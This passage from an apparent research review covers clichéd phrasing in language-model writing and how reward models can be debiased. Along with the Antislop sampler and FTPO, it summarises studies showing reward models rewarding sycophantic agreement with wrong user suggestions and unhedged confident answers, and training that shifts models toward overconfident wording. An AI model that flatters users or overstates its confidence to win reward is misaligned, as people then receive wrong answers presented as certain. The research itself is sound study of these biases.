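The ratio depends as much on the human text as on the model's. For single words, Paech and colleagues used wordfreq, a library of word frequencies from many kinds of writing. "Stammered" is more common in fiction than in most other text, and this difference probably accounts for part of its ratio of 2,043. For runs of words, they used Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg, which are closer to what the models wrote.

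*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measured 24 style features in 13 models, using two large training corpora, the Pile and Dolma, as references. Markdown headers, lines that begin with "#", are about 800 times as frequent in the Pile as in Dolma, perhaps because the Pile includes a lot of code, where "#" often begins a comment. OLMo 1B Instruct used headers at 2,097 times their rate in Dolma, which is about 2.6 times their rate in the Pile.

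Comparing models with different samples of human writing can even reverse the result. In Mahapatra's tests, models used em dashes at 18% of the human rate on average. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) found heavy overuse in 18 newer models when it compared their emails, essays, chat messages and social posts with human writing from before ChatGPT. Two of its four human corpora contained practically no em dashes, which leaves the ratio undefined. In the other two, people used at most 0.041 per 1,000 words, while the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5. Roongta and colleagues warn that the gap may partly reflect typography and the age of the corpora.

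The two papers also report different results for "delve". Mahapatra found "delve into" at 37 times its human rate on average, while the typical model in SlopBench used "delve" no more often than people did. The papers used different models, tasks and corpora. Mahapatra asked for essays on subjects such as remote work, which call for formal writing, and formal writing contains more stock phrases and lists than the average web page. This mismatch, which Mahapatra calls context shift, would raise the ratio even for a model that imitated human essays perfectly.

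Overusing certain phrases doesn't imply a small vocabulary. All 18 models had more varied vocabulary than the human reference in every kind of writing that Roongta and colleagues tested, though the shortness of some human texts may explain part of this. (All three researchers work for a company that sells an AI email program.)

Some researchers combine several counts into one score. *Output-Space Search* (2026) describes one that gives 60% of the weight to overused words, 25% to "not X, but Y" constructions and 15% to three-word runs. The weights are a matter of judgement, and rankings can depend on them. Roongta and colleagues tried 500 random sets of weights for their own score, and none reproduced the full ranking of the 18 models. They also found no clear evidence that the score matched readers' opinions. Its correlation with votes on their website was −0.12, but with so few models the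 true value could lie between −0.55 and 0.37.

### Where the habits come from

Some habits come from particular training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research that traced one model's recurring stories about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, may then strengthen these habits.

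Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, suggest a further reason why preference training misses the problem. They found "rather than" seven times as often in language-processing papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, and more often still in papers written by GPT models. Human raters and reward models, which score replies during training, both favour the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a rater who compares two short replies gives credit for each use but never experiences how tedious the phrase becomes over a whole paper. Their two annotators found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying, but seldom agreed on which ones.

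Mahapatra argues that preference training isn't the cause, because four base models did not differ significantly from their instruction-tuned versions. This is weak evidence. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, including from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral 7B and from 8 to 105 for OLMo 1B, and a significance test on 24 features with such uneven ratios can easily miss a real change.

### Instructions and banned tokens

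The easiest correction, asking a model to avoid clichés, may not work. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested 20 models in four languages. When the prompt asked for no clichéd names, the names became slightly more repetitive, though the change could be due to chance. Listing each model's 20 most frequent names and forbidding them worked much better. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters. Given the list, it named them often and kept using "Zorvath" and "Zephyrine".

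The software that runs a model can also ban a token by subtracting 100 from its logit, which makes its probability practically zero. But this blocks every word that starts with the token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" by its first token also blocks "cat". Banning "voice barely above a whisper" in this way blocks "voice". Each pattern added to the list blocks more words.

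Two other sampling methods address different problems. Exclude Top Choices removes the most probable tokens, whether or not the model overuses them. Don't Repeat Yourself blocks word sequences that have already appeared in the same text, so it cannot detect a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand stories.

### The Antislop sampler

The sampler that Paech and colleagues propose waits until the model has written a whole banned pattern. Unlike prior-aware decoding, it needs a list of patterns in advance. It works as follows:

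1. The model writes as usual, and the software checks the text for patterns on the list.
2. When it finds one, it deletes the text back to the start of the pattern.
3. It lowers the probability of the pattern's first token at that place only.
4. It draws a new token from the adjusted probabilities, and the model continues from there.

The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At 0 nothing changes. At 0.2 the probability falls to a hundredth, at 0.4 to a ten-thousandth, and at 1 to a ten-billionth, which is in effect a complete ban.

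A weaker ban allows a listed word when there is no good alternative. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model writes "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" had a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", had 0.0005. Setting s to 0.2 lowers the probability of "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The sampler also uses a min-p filter, which in this example discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the leading one. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as probable as "Tapestry", so "Tapestry" remains the only choice. The software then allows the word there to avoid an endless loop.

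At a strength of 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and "Mural" would be five times as likely. In the paper's tests, this setting removed about 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary stories but still let the model use a phrase when the prompt asked for it three times.

The list can also contain regular expressions, which match sentence forms instead of fixed words. With these, the sampler removed every "not X, but Y" construction from the output of Qwen3 4B, a small model that had used it heavily.

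The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, because each correction discards text the model has already written. With 1,000 patterns on the list, the model produced 69% fewer tokens per second, so the same amount of text took about 3 times as long. With 8,000 patterns, it produced 96% fewer, so the text took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, because few users would need such long lists and their software generates text in chunks before checking it. The sampler also needs access to the probabilities of alternative tokens.

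### How corrections become training pairs

Each time the sampler goes back, it creates a training example for Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the data-level fix that Paech and colleagues propose. The example has three parts:

- **Context:** the prompt and the story so far, such as "Once upon a time, Princess".
- **Rejected token:** the first token of the banned pattern, here "Elara".
- **Chosen tokens:** alternatives that passed the min-p filter, such as "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

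No person has to label anything. The training changes only the prediction of the next token after the context, and its loss adds three terms:

loss = L_preference + λ₁ × L_target + λ₂ × L_other

**The preference term** encourages each chosen token's logit to exceed the rejected token's by a margin m. If Δ is the difference between the two logits, the penalty for a chosen token is

ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

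and L_preference is a weighted average of these penalties. The weight is (m − Δ) / m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the margin is 2 and the logits are 5 for "Elara", 4 for "Nadia" and 6.5 for "Freya". "Nadia" is 1 below "Elara", so its penalty is 3.05 with a weight of 1. "Freya" is already 1.5 above, so its penalty is 0.97 with a weight of only 0.25. The weighted average is 2.63. Once a chosen token leads by 2 or more, its weight is zero and it no longer affects this term.

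**The target term** limits how far the chosen and rejected logits move from their original values. A move within a set allowance has no penalty, and the penalty for a larger move is the square of the excess. With an allowance of 1, a move of 3 has a penalty of 4.

The other term applies a squared penalty to changes in the logits of all other tokens, with no allowance. The penalties apply to logits rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to one. Lowering the probability of "Elara" raises the probability of every other token, so a penalty on probabilities would push unrelated logits to compensate.

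The limits affect both how many patterns FTPO removes and how well the model writes afterward. In one experiment on Gemma 3 12B, FTPO with its default settings removed 84.5% of the listed patterns and left the writing score at 67.9 out of 100, about the same as before training. When Paech and colleagues raised the margin so far that the preference term practically never switched off, FTPO removed 98% of the patterns, but the score fell to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words. Without the target term, the score was 39.7. With a much stronger target term, the writing stayed good, but FTPO removed only 56% of the patterns.

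### The four methods compared

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with token banning, the sampler and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one, and a setting called β controls how close the model stays to the original. FTPO and DPO used the same training examples, though DPO could use only one chosen token from each.

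The sampler removed all the listed patterns, and the writing score rose slightly above the original model's. Token banning with 8,000 patterns lowered the score from 67.8 to 28 and produced text with spelling errors, repetition and incoherent passages.

The table shows how the two kinds of training affected Gemma 3 12B. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set to 100. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

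| Training and list length | Patterns removed | Writing score | Long-story score | Lexical diversity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 97.7 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
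| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 81.9 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at each list length. The difference was greatest in long stories, where more repetition can build up. With a list of 8,000 patterns, FTPO removed only two percentage points more than DPO but preserved far more of the writing quality.

With 2,000 patterns, FTPO lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 points and the long-story score by 3.8. Both losses disappeared with 8,000, so they don't simply grow with the number of patterns.

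DPO did poorly in the table partly because β was set to 0.1. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, a β of 1.0 kept DPO's loss of writing quality below 1%. FTPO still did better, mainly because it removed 94.4% of the patterns, while DPO removed only 74.7%.

FTPO removed 89.5% of a list of 1,000 patterns from Mistral Small's output without lowering its writing score. It removed only 66.4% from Llama 3.3 70B's output. That model degraded easily during training, so Paech and colleagues changed only its final layer. All three models are from 2025 or earlier. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of similar habits, describes the direct evidence on the newest releases as uneven.

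### Who judged the writing

Language models gave all the writing scores. GPT-5 rated spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the long stories. These criteria work well for detecting the collapse caused by token banning, which is easy to recognise, but less well for finding clichés. The GPT-5 judge scored one story at a time, so its scores could not reflect that hundreds of other stories also had a heroine named Elara.

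The finding that FTPO does little damage is better supported than any claim that readers would enjoy the result more. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research in which language models judged writing with close to chance accuracy, and Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the comparison.

### Whether new clichés replace the old

The percentages of patterns removed count only patterns on the list. A model that stops writing "Elara" but names every heroine "Hemlock" would have a perfect suppression rate, and its lexical diversity would hardly change.

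Paech and colleagues' software can run a second pass to catch replacements. It bans the first list, generates new stories and adds any newly overused patterns. But their published settings for the list of 2,000 allow no additions on the second pass, so at least that version was not trained against replacements. There is some evidence that the replacements were limited. When Paech and colleagues grouped models and human authors by their most overused patterns, the FTPO version of Gemma came closer to the human authors than any other model did.

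*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* provides an independent test, using a measure that needs no list. It calculates the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

SR = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the total number of named characters, and the sum runs over all names. If ten characters include four Elaras and six characters with unique names, SR is (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 13%. SR can be split into names that were already overused and names that became overused later.

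SR averaged 7.3% across 19 models without correction. When the prompt banned each model's 20 favourite names, the share from those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while the share from other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The paper calls this a balloon effect, because pressing down one name makes another rise. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, used "Hemlock" 44 times. Still, the total fell by more than three quarters, so replacement undid only a small part of the benefit. The names also became stranger, with the share found in official name registers falling from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

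The paper also reports that new favourites emerged in a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. Its example is "Fitzwilliam", which appeared 51 times in a test where the prompt also banned the model's 20 most frequent names. This shows that the training didn't prevent replacements under a further ban, but not how many it caused by itself. The same model repeated its favourite English sentence openings half as often as before, while its dominant Spanish opening was unchanged. A list made from English stories seems to do little for other languages.

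A correction that keeps track of earlier outputs can catch replacements as they appear. In the paper's own method, speculative naming, the model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names with a probability for each set. A program counts the names used in earlier stories. In the strictest version, the program picks the most probable set in which each name accounts for less than 2% of all characters, both in the model's uncorrected stories and in the current run. If no set qualifies, it picks the one with the lowest total.

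This reduced SR to 0.4%, and most names stayed realistic. The method needs no access to logits but uses 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of the reduction came from the placeholders and the request for several sets, which lowered SR to 0.8% without any penalty for repetition. Three readers, including the paper's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. They found the new names more natural in six of the eight pairs where a majority had a preference, but eight pairs are too few to rule out chance.

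### Changing the training objective

A method that discourages all strong preferences would need no list of patterns. Mahapatra tried this with entropy regularisation, which rewards a model during pre-training for spreading its probabilities more evenly over the next token:

loss = prediction loss − λ × entropy

Mahapatra trained four small models from scratch (410 million parameters each) and compared their style with that of the Pile. An average ratio of 1 would match the human text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of four-word sequences in the output that are distinct.

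| Strength λ | Average ratio | Distance from 1 | Perplexity | Distinct four-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 48 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 54 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 239 | 70% |
| 5.0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 787 | 80% |

Mahapatra concludes that weak regularisation makes the problem 240% worse and strong regularisation improves it by 40.5%. The "weak" setting here is 1.0, but the weakest setting tested, 0.1, came closest to the human rates and barely increased perplexity. This contradicts the claim that only strong regularisation works. The two percentages also use different measures. The 240% is the rise in the average ratio, from 0.63 to 2.16, and the 40.5% is the fall in the distance from 1.

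An average ratio near 1 can also hide large errors in opposite directions. Without regularisation, the model used "landscape" at 19 times its human rate and never used em dashes. Averaging each feature's distance from 1 avoids this problem. For the individual ratios that Mahapatra reports, this average falls from 1.71 without regularisation to 1.06 at a strength of 5. But "landscape" accounts for the entire improvement, and the average for the other features rises slightly, from 0.97 to 0.99.

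The strongest setting also made the model far worse at predicting ordinary text. Mahapatra attributes the high perplexity to greater diversity. But random words would also have high perplexity and few repeated runs, and no reader or fluency test checked whether the output made sense. The paper's comparison with commercial models, whose average ratios were 7 to 12 away from 1, doesn't support regularisation either, because the small model was only 0.37 away without it.

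## Reward models: answer length, hedging and position

Preference training often uses a second model in place of human raters. This reward model reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better replies. Developers train it on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In the usual design, the probability that reply 1 is better than reply 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

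P(1 is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If a reward model scores one reply a point higher than another, the probability it assigns to raters preferring that reply is 73%. Training adjusts the model's weights until the preferred replies tend to have the higher rewards, and any feature those replies share can help raise their rewards. If the raters chose the longer reply in 60% of pairs, a reward model could get 60% of the pairs right by measuring length alone.

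Developers use the rewards in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. Rewards can also decide which reply counts as preferred in new training pairs for DPO, or guide reinforcement learning directly. With the penalty β for moving away from the starting model, described earlier, the best trade-off is

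P_trained ∝ P_start × e^(reward / β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and two replies are equally good, but the longer one gets 0.2 more reward. Training then multiplies the odds of the longer reply over the shorter one by e², or about 7.4. A small bias in a reward model can therefore become a strong bias in the model trained on it.

### A test with long, short and wrong answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models. The oldest, from 2023, is based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose models were trained with the same procedure from different base models. The fifth is from the Allen Institute for AI.

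In the test for length bias, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved each GSM8K problem 100 times, and one correct and one incorrect solution were kept, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model gave the correct solution a higher reward than the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
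|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

A model without a length bias would have the same accuracy in both columns. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions came from a preference for longer solutions. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was verbose.

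### Whether curated data caused the reversal

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long replies. If so, the curation overcorrected, and the new bias is harmful because the models sometimes rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

The experiment does not establish the cause, because no two of its models differ only in whether their data was curated. DeBERTa is also smaller and older than most of the others and has a different architecture. The three Skywork models share a training procedure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

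The rewriting may also have changed more than length. The prompt asked for more explanation and context, which gave an 8B model more chances to introduce mistakes. The paper describes checking the solutions before the rewriting but not after. If a rewritten solution contained a new mistake, a lower score for it would have been correct.

The newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, they tended to give longer replies higher rewards (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa). Longer replies may simply be better on that test, but the result suggests that any overcorrection is limited to certain kinds of text, such as padded maths solutions.

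Comparing replies of equal length would help separate these explanations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used such a control in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a study of social bias. They gave reward models a short context with two continuations, one that fitted the context but expressed a stereotype and one that was unrelated. Four of the five models they studied in depth preferred the stereotype in 87% to 95% of pairs. The unrelated sentences were shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4, so a preference for longer text could have produced this result. When they replaced the unrelated sentences with ones of matching length, the four models still preferred the stereotype in 88% to 96% of pairs, which rules out length as the main cause.

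The same models did favour longer text when asked to choose the more pleasant of two situations. Each extra token multiplied the odds that a model would choose a situation by about 1.07 to 1.15. This hardly affected accuracy, because the right and wrong options had nearly the same average length. A similar control for the maths test would pad an incorrect solution to 477 words. If accuracy recovered when both solutions were verbose, length would be the likely cause of the errors.

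### Null-space projection

Fein and colleagues correct a bias by removing one direction from the reward model's activations. They use the activations of the final layer at the last token of the reply, a list of numbers h. In most reward models, the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

reward = w · h + b

The correction has two steps. The first finds the direction p by subtracting the average activations for one kind of reply from the average for another, and scaling the result to length 1. For length bias, the two kinds are verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems:

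p = (mean of h_verbose − mean of h_concise) / its length

The second step, null-space projection, removes the component of h along p:

h_null = h − α (p · h) p

The strength α is normally 1. Suppose a reply has activations (3, 4) and the length direction is (0, 1). The component along that direction is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so the projection subtracts 4 × (0, 1) and leaves (3, 0). With α at 0.5, it would leave (3, 2).

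If the reward weights are (1, 0.5), this reply's reward falls from 5 to 3. A more concise reply with activations (3.5, 1) falls only from 4 to 3.5, so it now has the higher reward. Adding the same steering vector to both replies at this layer would change their rewards equally and not affect the ranking.

To correct several biases at once, the method first makes their directions perpendicular, so that it does not subtract a shared component twice. The table shows each bias before and after the correction, in percentage points. The length gap is accuracy with verbose solutions minus accuracy with concise ones. The hedging penalty is the accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure, averaged over four question sets. The position spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the correct answer's positions, A to D, on GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K.

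| Reward model | Length gap | Hedging penalty | Position spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 |

The projection closed most of the length gap in four of the five models. For DeBERTa, it did so by lowering accuracy on verbose solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%. This drop is the right result because DeBERTa cannot distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and its earlier accuracy came from the bias.

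### Hedging

Fein and colleagues tested for a bias against uncertainty by comparing "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They argue that a good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.

All five models tended to reward direct answers more than hedged ones, even when the answers were wrong. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork Llama 8B gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher reward in 0.7% of cases before the projection and 60.2% after it.

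The correction also weakened a justified preference. Before the correction, Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it ranked correctly. Afterward, the share was 65.4%. On questions it ranked incorrectly, the share fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. The corrected model therefore favored hedging more often where its ranking was wrong, but it also preferred an unnecessary hedge on about a third of the questions it ranked correctly.

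A second test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how well the reward model's preferred level matched its accuracy. At full strength, the projection raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. At half strength, the correlation was 0.33 for the Qwen model and 0.35 for the Llama model, and at a strength of 1.5 both were close to zero. The projection evidently removed some useful information, and choosing the right strength for a model requires questions with known answers.

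### Answer position

The position test resembles the earlier tests of letter preference in answering models, except that the reward model scores replies that name each option. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, while the four newer models scored higher when the correct answer came first than when it came last.

The projection reduced DeBERTa's spread on all four question sets, but it barely changed the spread of two of the newer models on GSM8K-MC. The results were also mixed when the prompt listed the options in a sentence without letters. On GSM8K, the gap in accuracy between first and last position fell from 7.5 to 2.5 points for Skywork Qwen 8B and from 24.3 to 19.1 for Skywork Llama 8B, but on MMLU it rose from 3.3 to 5.5 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B.

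### Effects on other prompts

Fein and colleagues used RewardBench2 to check whether the projection removes useful information. Average accuracy over the five models was 70.1% before any correction. It stayed at 70.1% after removing the hedging direction and fell to 69.3% after removing either the length or position directions, or several directions together. They counted a correction as harmless if it lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. That standard is lenient, since by their own account only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. However, no model lost more than 2.3 points.

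The length correction used a direction derived only from maths solutions, but it also changed how reward varied with length on RewardBench2. For DeBERTa, it cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For the newer models, it raised the correlation slightly, for example from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. These models' rewards already rose with length on RewardBench2, so the correction may have strengthened a length bias there, although Fein and colleagues regard the increase as the intended effect on models that penalise length.

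Best-of-N sampling is closer to how developers use reward models. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 replies to each prompt and let each reward model choose one. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, they built new directions from the longest and shortest replies to a separate set of prompts. The average absolute correlation between reward and length among replies to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In length-adjusted comparisons, the replies chosen by four corrected models beat those chosen by the originals 51% to 54% of the time, but those chosen by the corrected AllenAI model won only 46%.

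Choosing replies with the corrected models raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No newer model changed by more than 0.2 points, and the newer models' rewards had almost no correlation with length among these replies even before correction. The bias against verbose solutions therefore appears in the constructed test but seems to matter little when a model chooses among ordinary solutions.

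### Why sycophancy and style resisted correction

Sycophancy here means scoring an answer higher because the user suggested it. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer higher, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases.

Removing the direction for agreement also reduced helpful agreement. On reasoning tasks from BigBench, Skywork Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On GSM8K-MC, the AllenAI model agreed with wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and with correct ones less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

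A likely reason is that the model's activations are much the same whether it agrees with a user who is right or one who is wrong. Classifiers trained to separate the two cases did little better than guessing for most of the models. A user's suggestion is also sometimes good evidence, so a model should not ignore it altogether. Sycophancy therefore fits the definition of a mechanical bias less well than a preference for length does.

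The evidence for sensitivity to style is less clear. For each reply, Fein and colleagues measured how probable it was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models favoured replies that were relatively probable under Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The reward models may prefer familiar phrasing, or Qwen2.5 may assign higher probabilities to better replies. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction can remove the effect because style is mixed with content and varies by prompt, but they don't report testing this.

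### Low-complexity and high-complexity biases

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into two classes. Low-complexity biases (length, hedging and position) mostly lie along a simple direction that a projection can remove. High-complexity biases (sycophancy and style) are entangled with useful information. The distinction is practical, and they don't claim that the first class is strictly linear.

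The division is defined by whether the projection works, so the projection's success cannot by itself confirm it. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to detect each feature in the activations, removed the direction it used and trained a second one. If one direction holds all the information, the second classifier should do no better than chance, which is 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1.

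The AllenAI model's score for length fell from 0.996 to 0.509, as the theory predicts. The results for position and style fit the theory less well. Position scores fell from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54, and style scores fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62. These patterns are similar, although position belongs to the low-complexity class and style to the high-complexity class.

The classifier scores also did not predict where the projection would work. Position was easy to detect in Skywork Qwen 0.6B (0.889) and hard in DeBERTa (0.653), yet the correction greatly reduced the bias only in DeBERTa. A probe can detect a feature that the model does not use. If w is perpendicular to p, for example, removing p leaves every reward unchanged.

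The division is therefore more useful for describing a bias in a particular model than for classifying the bias itself. A better guide to the risk of a correction may be whether the unwanted feature carries useful information. Among equally correct answers, length carries little useful information, while agreement with the user carries a lot.

### Length penalties

A simpler correction subtracts a fixed amount for each character of the reply:

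corrected reward = reward − α × length

With α at 0.001, a reply loses one more point for every 1,000 extra characters. Huang and colleagues proposed a more flexible version that uses regression to estimate how reward typically varies with length, then subtracts the estimate.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both with its own method, CIRM. CIRM finds neurons whose activations correlate with length or with other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks, and sets those neurons to their median values. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The correct reply has the more elaborate style in the easy part of the benchmark, and the wrong reply does in the hard part.

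| Correction | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | GRM, easy | GRM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 86.2% | 47.6% |

The regression nearly removed GRM's bias but overcorrected FsfairX, which then scored 20 points higher when the correct reply was the plainer one. CIRM avoided losses on the easy part mainly because it changed little, and it left the gap between the two parts at about 40 points for both models.

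The regression has a further weakness if it pools replies to different prompts. Suppose requests for essays draw long replies with high rewards, and arithmetic questions draw short replies with low rewards. Reward then rises with length overall, even if length makes no difference among the replies to any one prompt, and a pooled correction would wrongly penalise the longer essays. In Fein and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, the regression cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the five models, and its average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With the projection, the average size within prompts was 0.04.

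Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to label pairs for DPO, so correcting the reward model at inference time also corrected the data used to train another model. With GRM's rewards, the fixed penalty made Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies 28% shorter on average. Its raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Which of the two measures is the better guide depends on how much of the lost length was padding.

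### Editing compared with retraining

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, compared a similar projection with retraining the reward model. Their method edits the reward weights instead of the activations:

w_new = w − λ × (w · c) / (c · c) × c

Here c is the direction in which the activations vary with a feature such as length or confidence. If the direction and strength are the same, this changes the rewards exactly as Fein and colleagues' projection does. BiasReducer chooses λ for each feature while limiting the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, it then selects the features that most affect the rewards, which doesn't require labels showing which replies are better.

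The comparison tested feature editing against two kinds of fine-tuning on five reward models. One kind followed RRM, a published method for making reward models more robust, and the other added pairs of replies rewritten to change one feature. On the hard part of RM-Bench, average accuracy was 52.5% originally, 54.5% after training on rewritten pairs, 56.8% after RRM, and 60.8% after editing several features. On a set of human judgements in which style conflicts with preference, editing added 18.0 points and RRM added about 5.

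Editing scores better here, but neither test can detect overcorrection. Both contain only cases where preferring the more elaborate reply gives the wrong answer, so a model that penalised elaborate replies would also score well. The regression method scored 80.1% on the hard part of RM-Bench but lost 29 points on the easy part. BiasReducer's limit on lost accuracy offers some protection, but results on the easy part would be a more direct check.

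### When one bias replaces another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning with a length penalty of up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. With the strongest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on MMLU stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both effects.

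Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because the pressure to write longer replies shifted to confident wording, which the reward model also favours. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score unhedged replies higher. A simpler explanation for part of the lost accuracy is that shorter replies leave less room to work out an answer. Lamparth and colleagues use "overcorrection" only for cases where quality falls without a shift to another bias, a broader meaning than replacing a bias with its opposite.

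Length-regularised preference training applies the length penalty within DPO, which has no separate reward model. When the preferred reply in a pair is the longer one, the training attributes part of the preference to length, so the model learns less from that pair. Lamparth and colleagues list a 2024 version by Park and colleagues among five methods for which quality fell in at least one setting. None of these papers directly compares length-regularised training with null-space projection.

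Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies cannot reveal a substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with identical scores on such a test, can improve one language model and harm another, because the two start from different replies. They recommend trying a correction on at least two language models from different families, through best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published methods, including the null-space projection, and found none with enough reported results to rule out a substitution. The projection's best-of-N tests measured length and quality but not whether the chosen replies had become more confident or sycophantic.

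## Language models as judges: steering vectors compared with prompting and retraining

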